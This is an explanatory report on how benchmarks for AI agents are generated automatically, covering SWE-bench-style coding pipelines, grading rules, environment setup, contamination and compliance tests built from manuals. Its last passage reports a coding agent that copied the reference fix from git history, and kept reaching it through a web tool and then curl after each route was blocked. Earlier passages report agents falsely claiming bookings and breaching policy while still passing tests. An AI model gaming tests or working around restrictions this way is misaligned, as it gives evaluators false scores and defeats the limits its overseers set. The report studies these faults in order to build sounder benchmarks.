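# Automatically generated benchmarks for AI agents: from coding tasks to tool use and compliance with written manuals

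## What a benchmark consists of, and why people automate making one

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way to grade attempts at them. Researchers run a model on every task, count the passes, and use the count to compare it with other models. Older benchmarks mostly consist of questions, such as which of four answers is right or what object a picture shows. Many newer ones test agents, which are language models that work in a loop, requesting an action, receiving the result, and requesting another until they stop. The actions are often tool calls, which are requests to run a named function with given arguments, such as `check_inventory(item)`.

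Writing agent tasks by hand is slow, so researchers have built benchmark generators, which are programs that produce tasks and ways to grade them. The best-developed generators make coding tasks. Generators for office work under written rules are newer and less settled.

### The parts of a task

A task has an instruction, an environment to act in, and a grader that checks whether an attempt passes. It usually also has a reference solution, the answer or course of action that the benchmark's makers consider correct.

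A very small coding task has all four. Django, a Python framework for building websites, once accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Repairing this bug is one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are drawn from real bug reports, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) prints it in full. The instruction is the bug report. The environment is Django's code before the repair. The reference solution is the Django developers' own change, which replaced `$` with `\Z` on two lines. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only at the very end.

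The grader is a set of tests that the agent never sees. Some are fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the original code and pass with the reference solution. Here, such a test only needs to submit a username ending in a line break and check that Django rejects it. The other tests pass both before and after the repair, and they catch fixes that break something else. An attempt succeeds if it passes every test. The grader doesn't compare the agent's code with the reference solution, which is there to show that the tests can be passed.

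For an office task, take a customer who wants a refund, an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company of that name. A second language model usually plays the customer and delivers the instruction in conversation. The environment is a database of tickets and refunds, with tools for reading and changing it. A reference solution would be a list of tool calls that settles the matter properly. Anthropic's example combines several graders:

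- The database must show the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed. This is final-state grading, which compares the environment with a target state after the agent has finished.
- The agent must have verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and sent a confirmation. These are trace-level checks, yes-or-no conditions on the trace, the ordered record of the agent's tool calls.
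- The agent should have shown empathy and explained the resolution clearly. An LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, scores this part.

An agent can tell a customer that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, so its messages alone are weak evidence that it completed the task.

### Structured tasks, and a hardware order that is not one

The Django repair is an accuracy-scored structured task. The input is fixed, a program can check the output, and the score is the share of tasks passed, so an agent that passes 400 of 500 scores 80%. An agent's results vary from run to run, so researchers often repeat each task and report either pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all k do. An agent that succeeds on three attempts in four has a pass^3 of about 42%, which matters to a company whose customers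 each get one attempt.

Office work governed by a manual does not fit this pattern well. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates compliance tests from manuals, uses the example of an employee who needs a monitor. If the warehouse has one, the agent must assign someone to pick it from the shelf and must not buy a new one. If not, the agent may create a purchase order, but only after consulting the company's legacy portal.

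Suppose the monitor is out of stock. One agent checks the warehouse and then the portal, another checks them in reverse order, and a third checks the warehouse twice out of caution. All three comply. A fourth breaks the rules by skipping the portal. All four leave the same purchase order in the database, so a grader that checks only the database will pass them all.

Code also allows many right answers, but the tests run the finished program, and how the agent wrote it rarely matters. Anthropic advises developers to grade what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. That advice suits the Django bug. But a procurement manual prescribes some of the steps, so the grader has to check them, though one that accepted only one exact sequence of calls would fail two of the three compliant agents above.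 The grader needs to specify what the manual requires and forbids for this request and allow everything else. The manual covers many kinds of request, and most of it is irrelevant to any one of them, so a person or a program must first work out which rules apply.

In practice, agents often seem to reach the right result without behaving correctly. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined attempts that had passed tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark that grades mainly by final state. Depending on the model and the type of business, 27–78% of the successes involved a breach of policy, a false statement or a similar fault. An LLM judge identified these faults, so the exact range depends on how strictly it applied the rules. Breaches also vary in seriousness. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that agents with perfect scores on tau-bench's successor had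 sometimes done arithmetic in prose when the rules required the calculator tool, which is a real violation but much less serious than paying a refund without checking the customer's identity.

### Why people automate the work

The most obvious reason to automate is that making a benchmark by hand takes a lot of work. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), the writer of a single tool-use task must draft the instruction, set up the environment, derive the correct sequence of tool calls, and verify that the target state is consistent and reachable. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which announces a hand-made coding benchmark, reports that each expert contributor spent more than 40 hours per task. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional office work, drew on 256 experts with a mean of almost 13 years' experience. Other experts then redid a fifth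 of the tasks from scratch, and a tenth of the tasks still turned out to have some minor fault. The grader tends to take the most work. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) notes that in OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, the grader for each task took twice as much effort as the task itself.

A generator has to supply all of these parts. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that starts from logs of developers' conversations with coding agents. It reconstructs the software environment, writes an instruction from requirements scattered through the conversation, uses the developers' finished code as the reference solution, and writes the tests.

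Machine-made tasks are much cheaper, though the published figures do not measure quite the same thing. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), where agents write tasks for training other models, a usable task costs between $4.81 and $27.69, including rejected attempts. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), which builds tasks for personal assistants, reports $35 to $40 and one to two hours per accepted task. People still reviewed each task for realism and correctness, and the expense limited the benchmark to 40 tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) relied on trained annotators for about 90% of its tasks and used synthetic generation only as a source of ideas.

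Benchmarks also become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach its ceiling. By their index, which compares the spread of the top five scores with measurement noise, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks have high or very high saturation. The ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified score within 3.6 percentage points of each other, and Dong and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of them.

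The usual response is a harder set of tasks, which a generator can produce quickly. When Keren and colleagues generated new tasks in the three business areas of tau-bench's successor, one model's scores fell from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61.

Dong and colleagues think that people often blame a benchmark's tasks for a fault in its scoring. Their best evidence comes from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. The top ten models tie if a run passes by matching the median human contestant, but they fall into three distinguishable groups if the same runs keep their contest scores. The tasks could still separate the models, but pass/fail scoring hid the differences. A generator that produces thousands of pass/fail tasks has the same weakness. Having more tasks does help somewhat, since Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more test items tend to be less saturated, and large sets are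 affordable when tasks are cheap to make.

Another problem is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others about SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 turns per task, to see what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the reference solution or the exact wording of the instruction for at least some tasks. Given only the identifier of the username bug task, Gemini 3 Flash produced both the bug report and the fix. It might have been able to fix the bug without having seen the solution, but passing the task is no longer evidence that it could. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

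Agents with web access can do something similar without relying on memory, by finding the answer online during the test. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a line of work in which researchers regard new tasks, dated after a model's training data ends, as the only lasting remedy. Automatic generation makes a steady supply of new tasks practical, but it doesn't guarantee that their solutions are new, since an instruction written around an old public bug fix still has a solution that models may have seen.

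### What makes a generator good

Seven properties matter in judging a generator and the benchmarks it makes.

- Validity: right attempts pass and wrong ones fail.
- Solvability: a sufficiently able agent can pass, using only the instruction and the environment.
- Reproducibility: the same attempt gets the same verdict on another machine and on another day.
- Coverage: the tasks range over the work in question and do not keep repeating a few patterns of it.
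- Difficulty that separates models: stronger models score measurably higher than weaker ones.
- Freshness: the model did not meet the tasks or their solutions in training and cannot look them up during the test.
- Low cost per new domain: moving from airline bookings to, say, hardware procurement takes little human labour.

A benchmark is less valid if it passes agents that haven't done the task or fails agents that have. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returned nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks of tau-bench. Some of those tasks are requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so an agent that does nothing can pass them. OpenAI chose 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed and had engineers review them. They found serious flaws in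 the tests or the instruction in 59.4% of these tasks, though the rate across the whole benchmark is presumably lower because of how the tasks were chosen. In one of them, the tests call a function by a name that isn't in the instruction, so a correct repair fails unless the agent happens to guess the name.

Generating benchmarks automatically introduces new problems. In *BenchMeUp* (2026), where an agent assembles coding tasks from a written specification, 108 of 198 finished tasks had some stage that worked in the agent's container (a sealed-off software environment) but failed in a fresh one. Most often, the build relied on something the agent had installed or left behind. Re-running everything in a clean container easily catches this fault, but there is no equally easy way to test whether a grader is right.

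The properties also conflict with each other. Anthropic treats a task as probably broken if no strong model passes it in many attempts. A generator that discards all such tasks protects solvability, but it also loses any sound tasks that are just very hard, which are the ones that would reveal differences between the next generation of models.

The rest of this report starts with generators of coding tasks, and what running tests can ensure and what it misses. It then covers the parts that a benchmark for office agents needs: grading by result, by conduct or by a judge's opinion; tasks built from sequences of tool calls; scenarios and checks drawn from a manual; and validation of those checks against a second model of the same manual. It ends with what to do when a manual allows more than one right answer, and whether scores on a generated compliance benchmark measure what they appear to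 measure.

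## How coding benchmarks are generated

Most generators of coding tasks follow a method set out in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They start from the public record that open-source developers leave on GitHub, a website for sharing code. This record contains the problems that users reported, the changes that fixed them, and the tests that developers wrote to check those changes. Together these supply every part of a coding task except a working environment.

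### The SWE-bench recipe

A repository holds a project's code and its history. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue, a public ticket that describes it. A developer who wants to change the code submits a pull request, a proposed set of edits, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. The edits are written as a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add.

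In SWE-bench the issue is the instruction, the merged fix is the reference solution, and the project's tests are the grader. Jimenez and colleagues built the tasks in four steps:

1. They downloaded 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects.
2. They kept a pull request if the maintainers had merged it, if it resolved an issue (a script looked for phrases like "fixes #24") and if it edited a test file. A developer who edits the tests has probably added a check for the fix. This left 11,407.
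3. They split each patch in two. Edits to files with a word like "test" in their path became the test patch, and all other edits became the reference solution. The instruction consists of the issue's title and text, plus any comments from before the developer started on the fix, because later comments might give the solution away.
4. They installed the project as it stood before the fix, applied the test patch and ran the tests. Then they applied the reference solution and ran the same tests again. They kept a task if everything installed and ran and at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294.

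As in the Django example, an attempt succeeds only if it passes every fail-to-pass test without breaking what already worked. The median task has 51 tests of existing behaviour but only one fail-to-pass test, so often only one test checks whether the agent has fixed the bug.

Jimenez and colleagues also dropped tasks whose tests failed with an import or attribute error before the fix was applied. In Python, these errors usually mean that the code refers to a name that doesn't exist. Typically, the test calls a function that the fix introduced. The issue rarely includes the function's name, so even a skilled developer could pass only by guessing it. Dropping these tasks helps keep the benchmark solvable, but it also removes many feature requests, which normally introduce new names.

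Old code often fails with new versions of the libraries it depends on, so each task needs an environment from the right period. Jimenez and colleagues did not automate this step. They read every project's documentation and worked out the Python version, the libraries and the installation command for each release. This manual work is a large part of why SWE-bench covers only 12 projects. Django and the algebra system SymPy supply more than half of its tasks.

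### When a submission counts as correct

Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025), in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, write the grading rule in symbols. A task consists of six things:

- `R`, the original code, and `T`, its tests
- `I`, the issue text, and `E`, the environment in which the tests run
- `S*`, the developers' test patch, and `X*`, their code patch, which is the reference solution

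Applying a patch `X` to the code gives `R∘X`. Running a test `t` gives either P (pass) or F (fail), and P counts as better than F. The reference behaviour of a test is its pair of results before and after the developers' fix:

`b*(t) = exec(t, R) → exec(t, R∘X*)`

A fail-to-pass test has the behaviour F→P, and a test that guards existing behaviour has P→P. A test can also fail both times (F→F) or break when the developers apply their fix (P→F). Vergopoulos and colleagues rank F→P above F→F, and P→P above P→F. An agent's patch `X'` gives each test a behaviour `b'(t)` in the same way. The patch is correct if it matches or improves on the reference everywhere:

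`b'(t) ≥ b*(t)` for every test `t` in `T∘S*`

Here `T∘S*` is the set of tests after the developers' changes to it. The ranking does not compare F→P with P→P, and the rule does not need that comparison, because a test's result on the original code is the same whoever writes the fix. The rule therefore only compares behaviours with the same first letter. In practice, any test that passes with the developers' fix must also pass with the agent's.

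Here are three invented tests for the earlier Django bug, in which the site accepted usernames ending in a line break. Test 1 submits "anna" followed by a line break and checks that Django rejects it. Test 2 submits plain "anna" and checks that Django accepts it. Test 3 checks an unrelated date function that was already broken and that the developers' fix doesn't change.

| Patch | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Verdict |
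|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' fix (reference) | F→P | P→P | F→F | |
| Agent A rejects line breaks in its own way | F→P | P→P | F→F | correct |
| Agent B rejects every username | F→P | P→F | F→F | wrong |
| Agent C changes only a comment | F→F | P→P | F→F | wrong |
| Agent D fixes the username bug and the date function | F→P | P→P | F→P | correct |

Agent B's patch passes the fail-to-pass test and fails only Test 2. Agent D's patch does better than the developers' on Test 3 but gets no extra credit, because patches are graded only as correct or incorrect. A patch that broke something no test covers would also count as correct.

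### Automating the installation

Vergopoulos and colleagues wrote SetUpAgent to replace manual installation. It takes a list of repositories and tries to work out the right installation commands for each. An earlier generator, R2E, tried only default commands and discarded every project where they failed, which left it with 246 tasks.

The first step is to gather files likely to explain how to install the project. These include the README, the contributor guide, web pages that they link to, and the configuration for continuous integration, a service that automatically installs the project and runs its tests whenever somebody changes the code. A language model then extracts the installation and test commands from these files.

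An issue from April 2022, for example, concerns code written for the libraries of that time, and a newer library might break the code or make the reported bug disappear. SetUpAgent therefore sets its installer to ignore every package released after the day of the issue.

Next, SetUpAgent runs the commands in a clean container. In one example, the run stops because the module `rustworkx` is missing. SetUpAgent passes the error message to the language model, which adds a command to install the module, again in a version no newer than the issue. If the tests run but some fail, the model uses the log to classify the cause as a wrong test command, a faulty installation or a real bug in the project. It revises the commands in the first two cases. SetUpAgent stops after four rounds.

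Finally, the model checks the printed output to determine whether the installation worked, and a parser (a small program that reads the log) counts the passing tests. SetUpAgent accepts the environment if at least 95% of tests pass. Requiring 100% would exclude every project whose own bugs make a test fail. The lower threshold lets through small installation faults, such as a missing library that breaks 3% of the tests. Those tests fail with and without the developers' fix, so they are not used for grading. This makes the grader slightly weaker, but a correct submission still passes.

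Vergopoulos and colleagues used SetUpAgent to build SWEE-Bench, starting from the 8,000 most downloaded Python packages:

| Stage | Repositories | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Packages at the start | 8,000 | |
| Repository found on GitHub | 7,057 | |
| After preprocessing | 5,097 | |
| Permissive licence | 3,800 | |
| At least one merged pull request that resolves an issue and edits a test file | 2,377 | |
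| SetUpAgent installs the project for the latest such request | 514 | |
| Up to ten such requests from each project | | 2,115 |
| SetUpAgent installs the matching version | | 1,513 |
| At least one fail-to-pass test | 366 | 885 |

Installing a project for the first time is the hardest step, and SetUpAgent succeeded for only 22% of the repositories that reached this step. Once it has commands that work for one version, it starts from them when installing other versions, and its success rate rises to 72%.

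A second benchmark, SWA-Bench, covers applications instead of libraries and has 535 tasks from 44 repositories. Vergopoulos and colleagues used its 154 candidate repositories to test which parts of SetUpAgent matter. The full program installed 44 of the repositories, but only 11 without the rounds of repair. It installed 33 when it read only the continuous-integration files, and 15 when it read only text files such as the README. The continuous-integration files are probably the better guide because a machine runs them at every change, which exposes mistakes, whereas a README can go out of date without anyone noticing.

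The researchers also looked closely at five failures. In four of them, the installation instructions were at least two links away from the repository. In three, the only documented way to run the tests was to start further containers, which SetUpAgent doesn't support.

The wider choice of projects changed some models' scores. The median SWEE-Bench project has 365 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity), compared with 16,000 in SWE-bench, and the average reference fix in SWEE-Bench edits 170 lines instead of 41. GPT-4o, running in an agent called AutoCodeRover, solved 16.6% of SWE-bench tasks, 15.1% of SWEE-Bench and 10.2% of SWA-Bench. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored between 8% and 9% on all three. GPT-4o's score on a few famous libraries therefore overstated how well it would do on ordinary applications, though contamination may explain part of the gap.

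### Larger pipelines and more languages

Later generators followed the same steps but broadened each one. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 21,000 Python tasks, and its successor, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), covers 20 programming languages. Both are mainly collections for training agents, although 294 of the SWE-rebench tasks serve as a benchmark. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark covering 11 languages.

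| Generator | Pull requests at the start | Tasks | Repositories | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 93,139 | 2,294 | 12 | 1 |
| SWE-rebench | about 450,000 | 21,336 | 3,468 | 1 |
| SWE-Bench++ | 137,048 | 11,133 | 3,971 | 11 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 29.5 million | 32,079 | 3,617 | 20 |

The starting counts are not comparable because the one for SWE-rebench V2 was taken before any filtering for tests or linked issues, while the one for SWE-Bench++ already excludes small and inactive projects.

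Most projects still drop out at the installation stage. In SWE-rebench, a language model reads the project's files, writes up to three installation recipes, and revises them when they produce errors. This worked for at least one task in 31% of repositories. To save effort, SWE-rebench groups tasks by project version and installs each group once.

SWE-rebench V2 uses an agent to install each repository. The agent works inside the container, trying commands and responding to the results. Badertdinov and colleagues compared it with a fixed sequence of model calls on 103 tasks for which they had a working manual installation. An attempt succeeded only if it produced exactly the same fail-to-pass tests as the manual installation. With one attempt, the fixed sequence succeeded on 12% of tasks and the best version of the agent on 27%. With ten attempts, the fixed sequence reached 16% and the agent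 63%, evidently because the fixed sequence keeps failing at the same obstacles, while a new run of the agent often finds a way around them. For the full dataset, they nevertheless ran the agent only once per repository. The model calls cost about 9 cents a run, or roughly $1,900 for all 21,692 repositories. Building the containers to check the tasks took 26,400 hours of computing.

Wang and colleagues give the model less freedom. For each language, they wrote a template for a Dockerfile, the file that specifies how to build a container, and left blanks for details such as the language version and the installation commands. The model inspects the repository and fills in the blanks. If the build fails, the model is given the error and tries again, up to five times. The system then checks that the tests run. Of the 2,377 pull requests that Vergopoulos and colleagues had selected for SWEE-Bench,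 this method produced working environments for 2.37 times as many as SetUpAgent did. Its success rate ranges from 41% for Python and Go to about 10% for C, C++ and C#.

In compiled languages such as C++, the tests run a program built from the source code beforehand. If that program isn't rebuilt after a patch, the tests check the old version, and the fix appears to do nothing. The agent in SWE-rebench V2 therefore has to add a rebuilding step.

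All these generators favour projects that are easy to install. Badertdinov and colleagues note that their tasks have to fit into a single container, which rules out systems with several services or external databases. A company with such systems can learn less from these benchmarks than it might expect from the number of repositories they cover.

### Reading the test results

Grading requires the result of each individual test, but test programs report results in many formats. Fixed parsers work only for common formats. In SWE-rebench V2, a language model reads some logs from each repository and writes a parser for them. SWE-Bench++ tries fixed parsers first and has a model write one only when they fail. Without these generated parsers, SWE-Bench++ would have lost 16% of its tasks.

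A generated parser could have errors that are hard to notice, such as reporting every test as passed. Wang and colleagues check for this by having a model alter some tests so that they must fail, and they accept the parser only if it reports the failures.

Some tests also give different results on identical code, perhaps because they depend on timing. SWE-Bench++ and SWE-rebench V2 run each task three times and discard it if the results vary. This removed 970 of 33,049 tasks in SWE-rebench V2.

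### Recovering requests for new features

SWE-bench drops tasks whose tests call a function that didn't exist before the change. Suppose a user asks for a function that exports a report as a spreadsheet, and a developer adds `export_xlsx` along with tests that call it. On the old code, those tests stop with an import or attribute error in Python, and in a compiled language the test program doesn't build.

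Wang and colleagues distinguish bug fixes from feature requests by running the tests on three versions of the project: the original code, the original code with the new tests added, and the code with the whole pull request applied. If the version with only the new tests builds, the pipeline treats the task as a bug fix and applies the ordinary fail-to-pass rule. If it fails to build because something the tests need is missing, the pipeline classifies the task as a feature request and counts newly added tests that pass in the final version as fail-to-pass tests. In a sample of 488 tasks, 38.5% of the issues were feature requests, compared with about 9% in SWE-bench.

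This brings back the naming problem that SWE-bench avoided, since an agent that calls its function `save_as_spreadsheet` would fail tests that expect a different name. In SWE-Bench++, an LLM judge compares the issue with the tests. If the tests depend on details missing from the issue, the pipeline takes the names and arguments of the relevant functions from the reference solution and adds them to the instruction as hints. SWE-rebench V2 supplies similar hints with its tasks. The hints reveal a little of the developers' design, but this seems acceptable because they let an agent pass without guessing.

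### Filtering out unclear issues

Developers write issues for people who already know the project, and some are too vague for anyone else to act on. For SWE-bench Verified, people read the issues and removed the unclear ones. The large generators use models to filter issues, but the models are not very good at it.

Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on those human judgements to label each SWE-rebench task for the clarity of its issue, the correctness of its tests and its difficulty. On 413 held-out examples, the clarity label was right 79% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would score 80%, because 329 of the examples belong to the same class. The label for correct tests was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the most common answer, and the difficulty label was right 81% of the time, compared with 76%. SWE-rebench includes the labels and lets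 users decide whether to filter by them, but these results give little reason to rely on the clarity label.

SWE-rebench V2 filters out unclear issues with three LLM judges from different developers, keeping a task only if all three find its issue clear enough. This removed 8,300 of 41,349 tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues had compared possible judges with human labels for 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. With the prompt they chose, 83% of the issues that a judge labeled unclear had also been labeled unclear by humans, but the judge found only 10% of all the issues that humans had labeled unclear. Requiring approval from three judges should catch more, but many unclear issues probably still got through.

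Badertdinov and colleagues looked for remaining faults by running seven models on 300 of the finished tasks. They found tests that depended on unstated names, and issues that relied on web pages the agent might not be able to open. They then used a model to label the tasks for such faults, and compared models on samples of clean and suspect tasks with a similar mix of languages and patch sizes. Within three attempts, the models solved 26–34% of the clean tasks and 4–8% of those with a suspected fault. The labels therefore seem to identify tasks where failure is weak evidence about the agent's ability.

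Requiring that a pull request be linked to an issue excludes most candidates. Of 8.6 million pull requests with tests in SWE-rebench V2, only about 800,000 had such a link. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore released another 120,000 tasks with instructions that a model wrote from the pull request's description and patch. Because the model sees the patch, its instructions can reveal the solution. An LLM judge compared 509 instructions written this way with existing reference descriptions of the same tasks and found that 23% revealed some detail of the implementation and 2.4% revealed the solution outright.

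*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach for software security, automatically building tasks from real software.

### Writing new problems from existing code

A generator can also do without issues and fixes. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCodeBench*, have a language model write programming problems, complete with solutions and tests. The obvious danger is that the model gets the expected answers wrong. They avoid it by running code to obtain the answers and by writing the problem last:

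1. A model, DeepSeek-V3, takes a piece of real code from GitHub and turns it into a self-contained solution. Along with the solution it writes test inputs. Up to three simple ones will serve as public examples, and seven or more, including unusual cases, stay hidden.
2. A sandbox, an isolated system for running code, executes the solution on these inputs and records the outputs.
3. The model combines the inputs and outputs into test functions, and the sandbox confirms that the solution passes them.
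4. The model writes the problem text from the solution and the tests. The text has to state the programming language, the names of all functions that the tests call, and the format of inputs and outputs. It includes the public examples and must not hint at the solution.

With this order, whatever the code does counts as the right answer, and the problem text has to describe it correctly. That description can still be wrong or incomplete. Suppose the code computes the median of a list and returns the lower of the two middle values when the list has an even number of entries. If the text only asks for "the median", an agent that averages the two middle values fails, although it did what the text asked.

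The problems then go through three filters. First, the generator removes easy problems by having a weaker model attempt each one ten times and discarding those the model solves every time. This removed 25% of the Python problems. Then another model, DeepSeek-R1, checks the tests against the problem text for mismatched names, random or unrepeatable results, requirements that the text doesn't mention, and similar faults. Finally, the generator sorts the problems by topic and draws from each topic in turn, so that no one kind of problem dominates.

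The result is 3,920 problems in 20 programming languages. Only the problems in six of the languages went through the whole process. For the other 14, which had less varied code to draw on, the generator translated unused problems from the first six and then applied the filters.

Six professional annotators checked problems in the six original languages and judged 87.6% of them valid, so about one in eight has a fault that the filters missed. The share of translated problems that are valid is unknown. The faults mattered little for the models of August 2025. In the six original languages, Claude Opus 4 solved 44.6% of the problems and all the tested models together solved 66.9%, so most failures were on solvable problems. If a model scored close to 88%, most of its remaining failures could come from faulty problems.

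A benchmark written by one company's model might favour that company's models. Chou and colleagues tracked five models' scores through the filters. Removing easy problems lowered every score, and lowered DeepSeek-V3's slightly more than those of the strongest rivals. Filtering with DeepSeek-R1 raised that model's own score by 7.5 points, but it also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 7.0 and o3's by 6.8. The ranking hardly changed, and the researchers conclude that the bias is minimal. But their comparison only covers the filters. A DeepSeek model had already written all the problems, so any advantage from the writing itself would not show up.

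### Whole projects, with an agent as grader

In *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generate tasks in which an agent builds a whole program from a written specification, rather than solving a small problem as in AutoCodeBench or changing an existing program as in SWE-bench. Their benchmark, PRDBench, has 50 Python projects based on real user requests, university course projects and theses.

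For each project, a coding agent expands an idea into a detailed requirements document. A model then outlines the tests, and the agent writes a provisional version of the program and a full list of criteria for grading it. People run the tests and check whether the expected results fit the requirements. They describe any problems, and the agent corrects them. Fu and colleagues keep only projects that have gone through at least five rounds of review and correction. They then delete the provisional program so the agents being tested have to write their own.

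People still do part of the work, but they need less expertise than they would to write the tests. Annotators with an undergraduate knowledge of software took about eight hours per project.

Of the 1,258 criteria, 408 are ordinary software tests, 732 involve typing commands into the finished program and checking its replies, and 118 compare the program's output files with reference files. In one project, the program chooses a site for a logistics centre to supply McDonald's restaurants in the Chinese province of Anhui. A software test checks that the calculated coordinates are plausible for the province. Another criterion requires a chart showing the restaurants as blue points and the centre as a red one, with labelled axes and a legend.

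An ordinary test script couldn't easily check the chart, so Fu and colleagues use an agent as the grader. It runs the prescribed commands, reads logs and files, and can pass images to a model that interprets them. It then gives each criterion 2 points if the result is right, 1 if the program runs but the result is wrong, and 0 if the program doesn't run.

The grader is a fairly small open model, trained for reliability on 911 grading examples whose scores matched those of human annotators. On work by coding agents that were not in its training data, its scores matched the human ones for 92.7% of criteria, compared with 55.5% for the same model without the training, 87–88% for three general-purpose models, and 95.8% for human graders. When grading was run three times, the trained grader gave the same score each time for 94% of criteria.

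These are good figures for an LLM judge, but the average project has 25 criteria, so the grader will get about two of them wrong. Running a test suite has no comparable source of error. The training also required a large amount of human grading, which Fu and colleagues regard as a one-time effort.

Agreement was this high only when the program under test had to accept the exact commands in the criteria. Fu and colleagues also tried letting agents design their programs freely, with the grader adapting the tests to each design. The agents ranked roughly the same, but the gaps between them shrank. When a criterion failed, the researchers could not easily tell whether the program was faulty or the grader had adapted the test badly, so they recommend fixed commands for now.

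## What execution tests secure in coding benchmarks and what they miss

Generators of coding tasks secure some of the seven properties of a good benchmark much better than others:

| Property | How coding generators pursue it | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Containers and repeated test runs | Well, apart from infrastructure faults |
| Solvability | Running the reference solution | Partly: some patch passes, but the instruction may omit what the tests check |
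| Coverage | Thousands of repositories | Well, for projects that a program can install |
| Freshness | Tasks newer than the model | Well at first, less as the tasks age |
| Difficulty that separates models | Dropping tasks that are too easy or impossible | Partly: the best models soon reach the ceiling |
| Low cost per new domain | One pipeline for many projects and languages | Well, as long as the work is code with tests |
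| Validity | Fail-to-pass tests and tests of existing behaviour | Poorly for a large minority of tasks |

### Containers and reference solutions

A container gives every attempt the same code, libraries and settings, so a test suite usually produces the same result on any machine. When results differ, the cause is mostly infrastructure. Badertdinov and colleagues, who run a public leaderboard on SWE-rebench tasks, once found that several of their containers had fallen back to dates in the 1970s, which broke tests that depended on the time. Some tests also contact an outside website and fail when it is down. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, 731 of them public. They found that its test program could start up to 128 parallel processes for a small test file and crash without running any test, so that an agent failed even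 if its repair was correct.

Running the reference solution proves that at least one patch passes the tests, but not that anyone could write such a patch from the instruction, because the developers who wrote the original fix often knew more than the issue's text contains. Dan and colleagues used a stricter check when they revised SWE-Bench Pro. They included a revised task only if an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution could write a solution from the revised instruction that passed the hidden tests. This check takes an engineer's time for every task, so it is impractical when generating thousands of them. SWE-rebench comes with no guarantee that all its tasks are solvable or well described.

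### Freshness, and answers within reach

Generators record the dates of issues and fixes, so researchers can compare a model's success rate on tasks from before and after its cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Vergopoulos and colleagues did this in 2025 for three models that are now old:

| Model | SWA-Bench, before cutoff | SWA-Bench, after cutoff | SWEE-Bench, before cutoff | SWEE-Bench, after cutoff |
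|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 7.2% | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.4% | 7.2% | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11.0% | 9.1% | 13.6% | 9.8% |

GPT-4o's drop on the newer SWA-Bench tasks is the only statistically significant one (p = 2.65%), and it suggests that the model had learned something about the older tasks in training. The evidence is thin, because if there were no real effect, at least one of six independent comparisons would still look this strong about 15% of the time. The newer tasks may also have been harder. Vergopoulos and colleagues think SWEE-Bench is less prone to contamination because it draws on less popular projects.

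The leaderboard that Badertdinov and colleagues run relies on the same kind of dates. It marks a result as possibly contaminated if it includes issues older than the model's release. They check recent Python tasks from their pipeline by hand and run about thirty models on them with the same simple agent program. They draw 10% more tasks than they need, because some faults show up only when an agent tries the task. Each model attempts every task five times, and the leaderboard gives the average success rate and pass@5. Andriushchenko (2026), in *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, counts 860 tasks as of June, sorted by month. The maintainers now add tasks in larger batches instead of a small set each month, such as the 110 tasks from March to May 2026 that AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes. New tasks protect against contamination only temporarily, since a task that was new in June may be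 in the training data of a model released in December.

Dates also don't stop an agent from looking up the fix during the test. Badertdinov and colleagues had set each project back to its state before the fix, but the container still held the later changes in the project's version history. Claude Code, a coding agent, listed that history with `git log --all`, found the fix and copied it. After the team deleted the later history, the agent opened the original pull request with a web tool. When the team restricted that tool, the agent fetched the same page with `curl`, a command-line program. The research group Epoch AI avoids both problems in its runs of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark by deleting all history after the issue and blocking network access, as described in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

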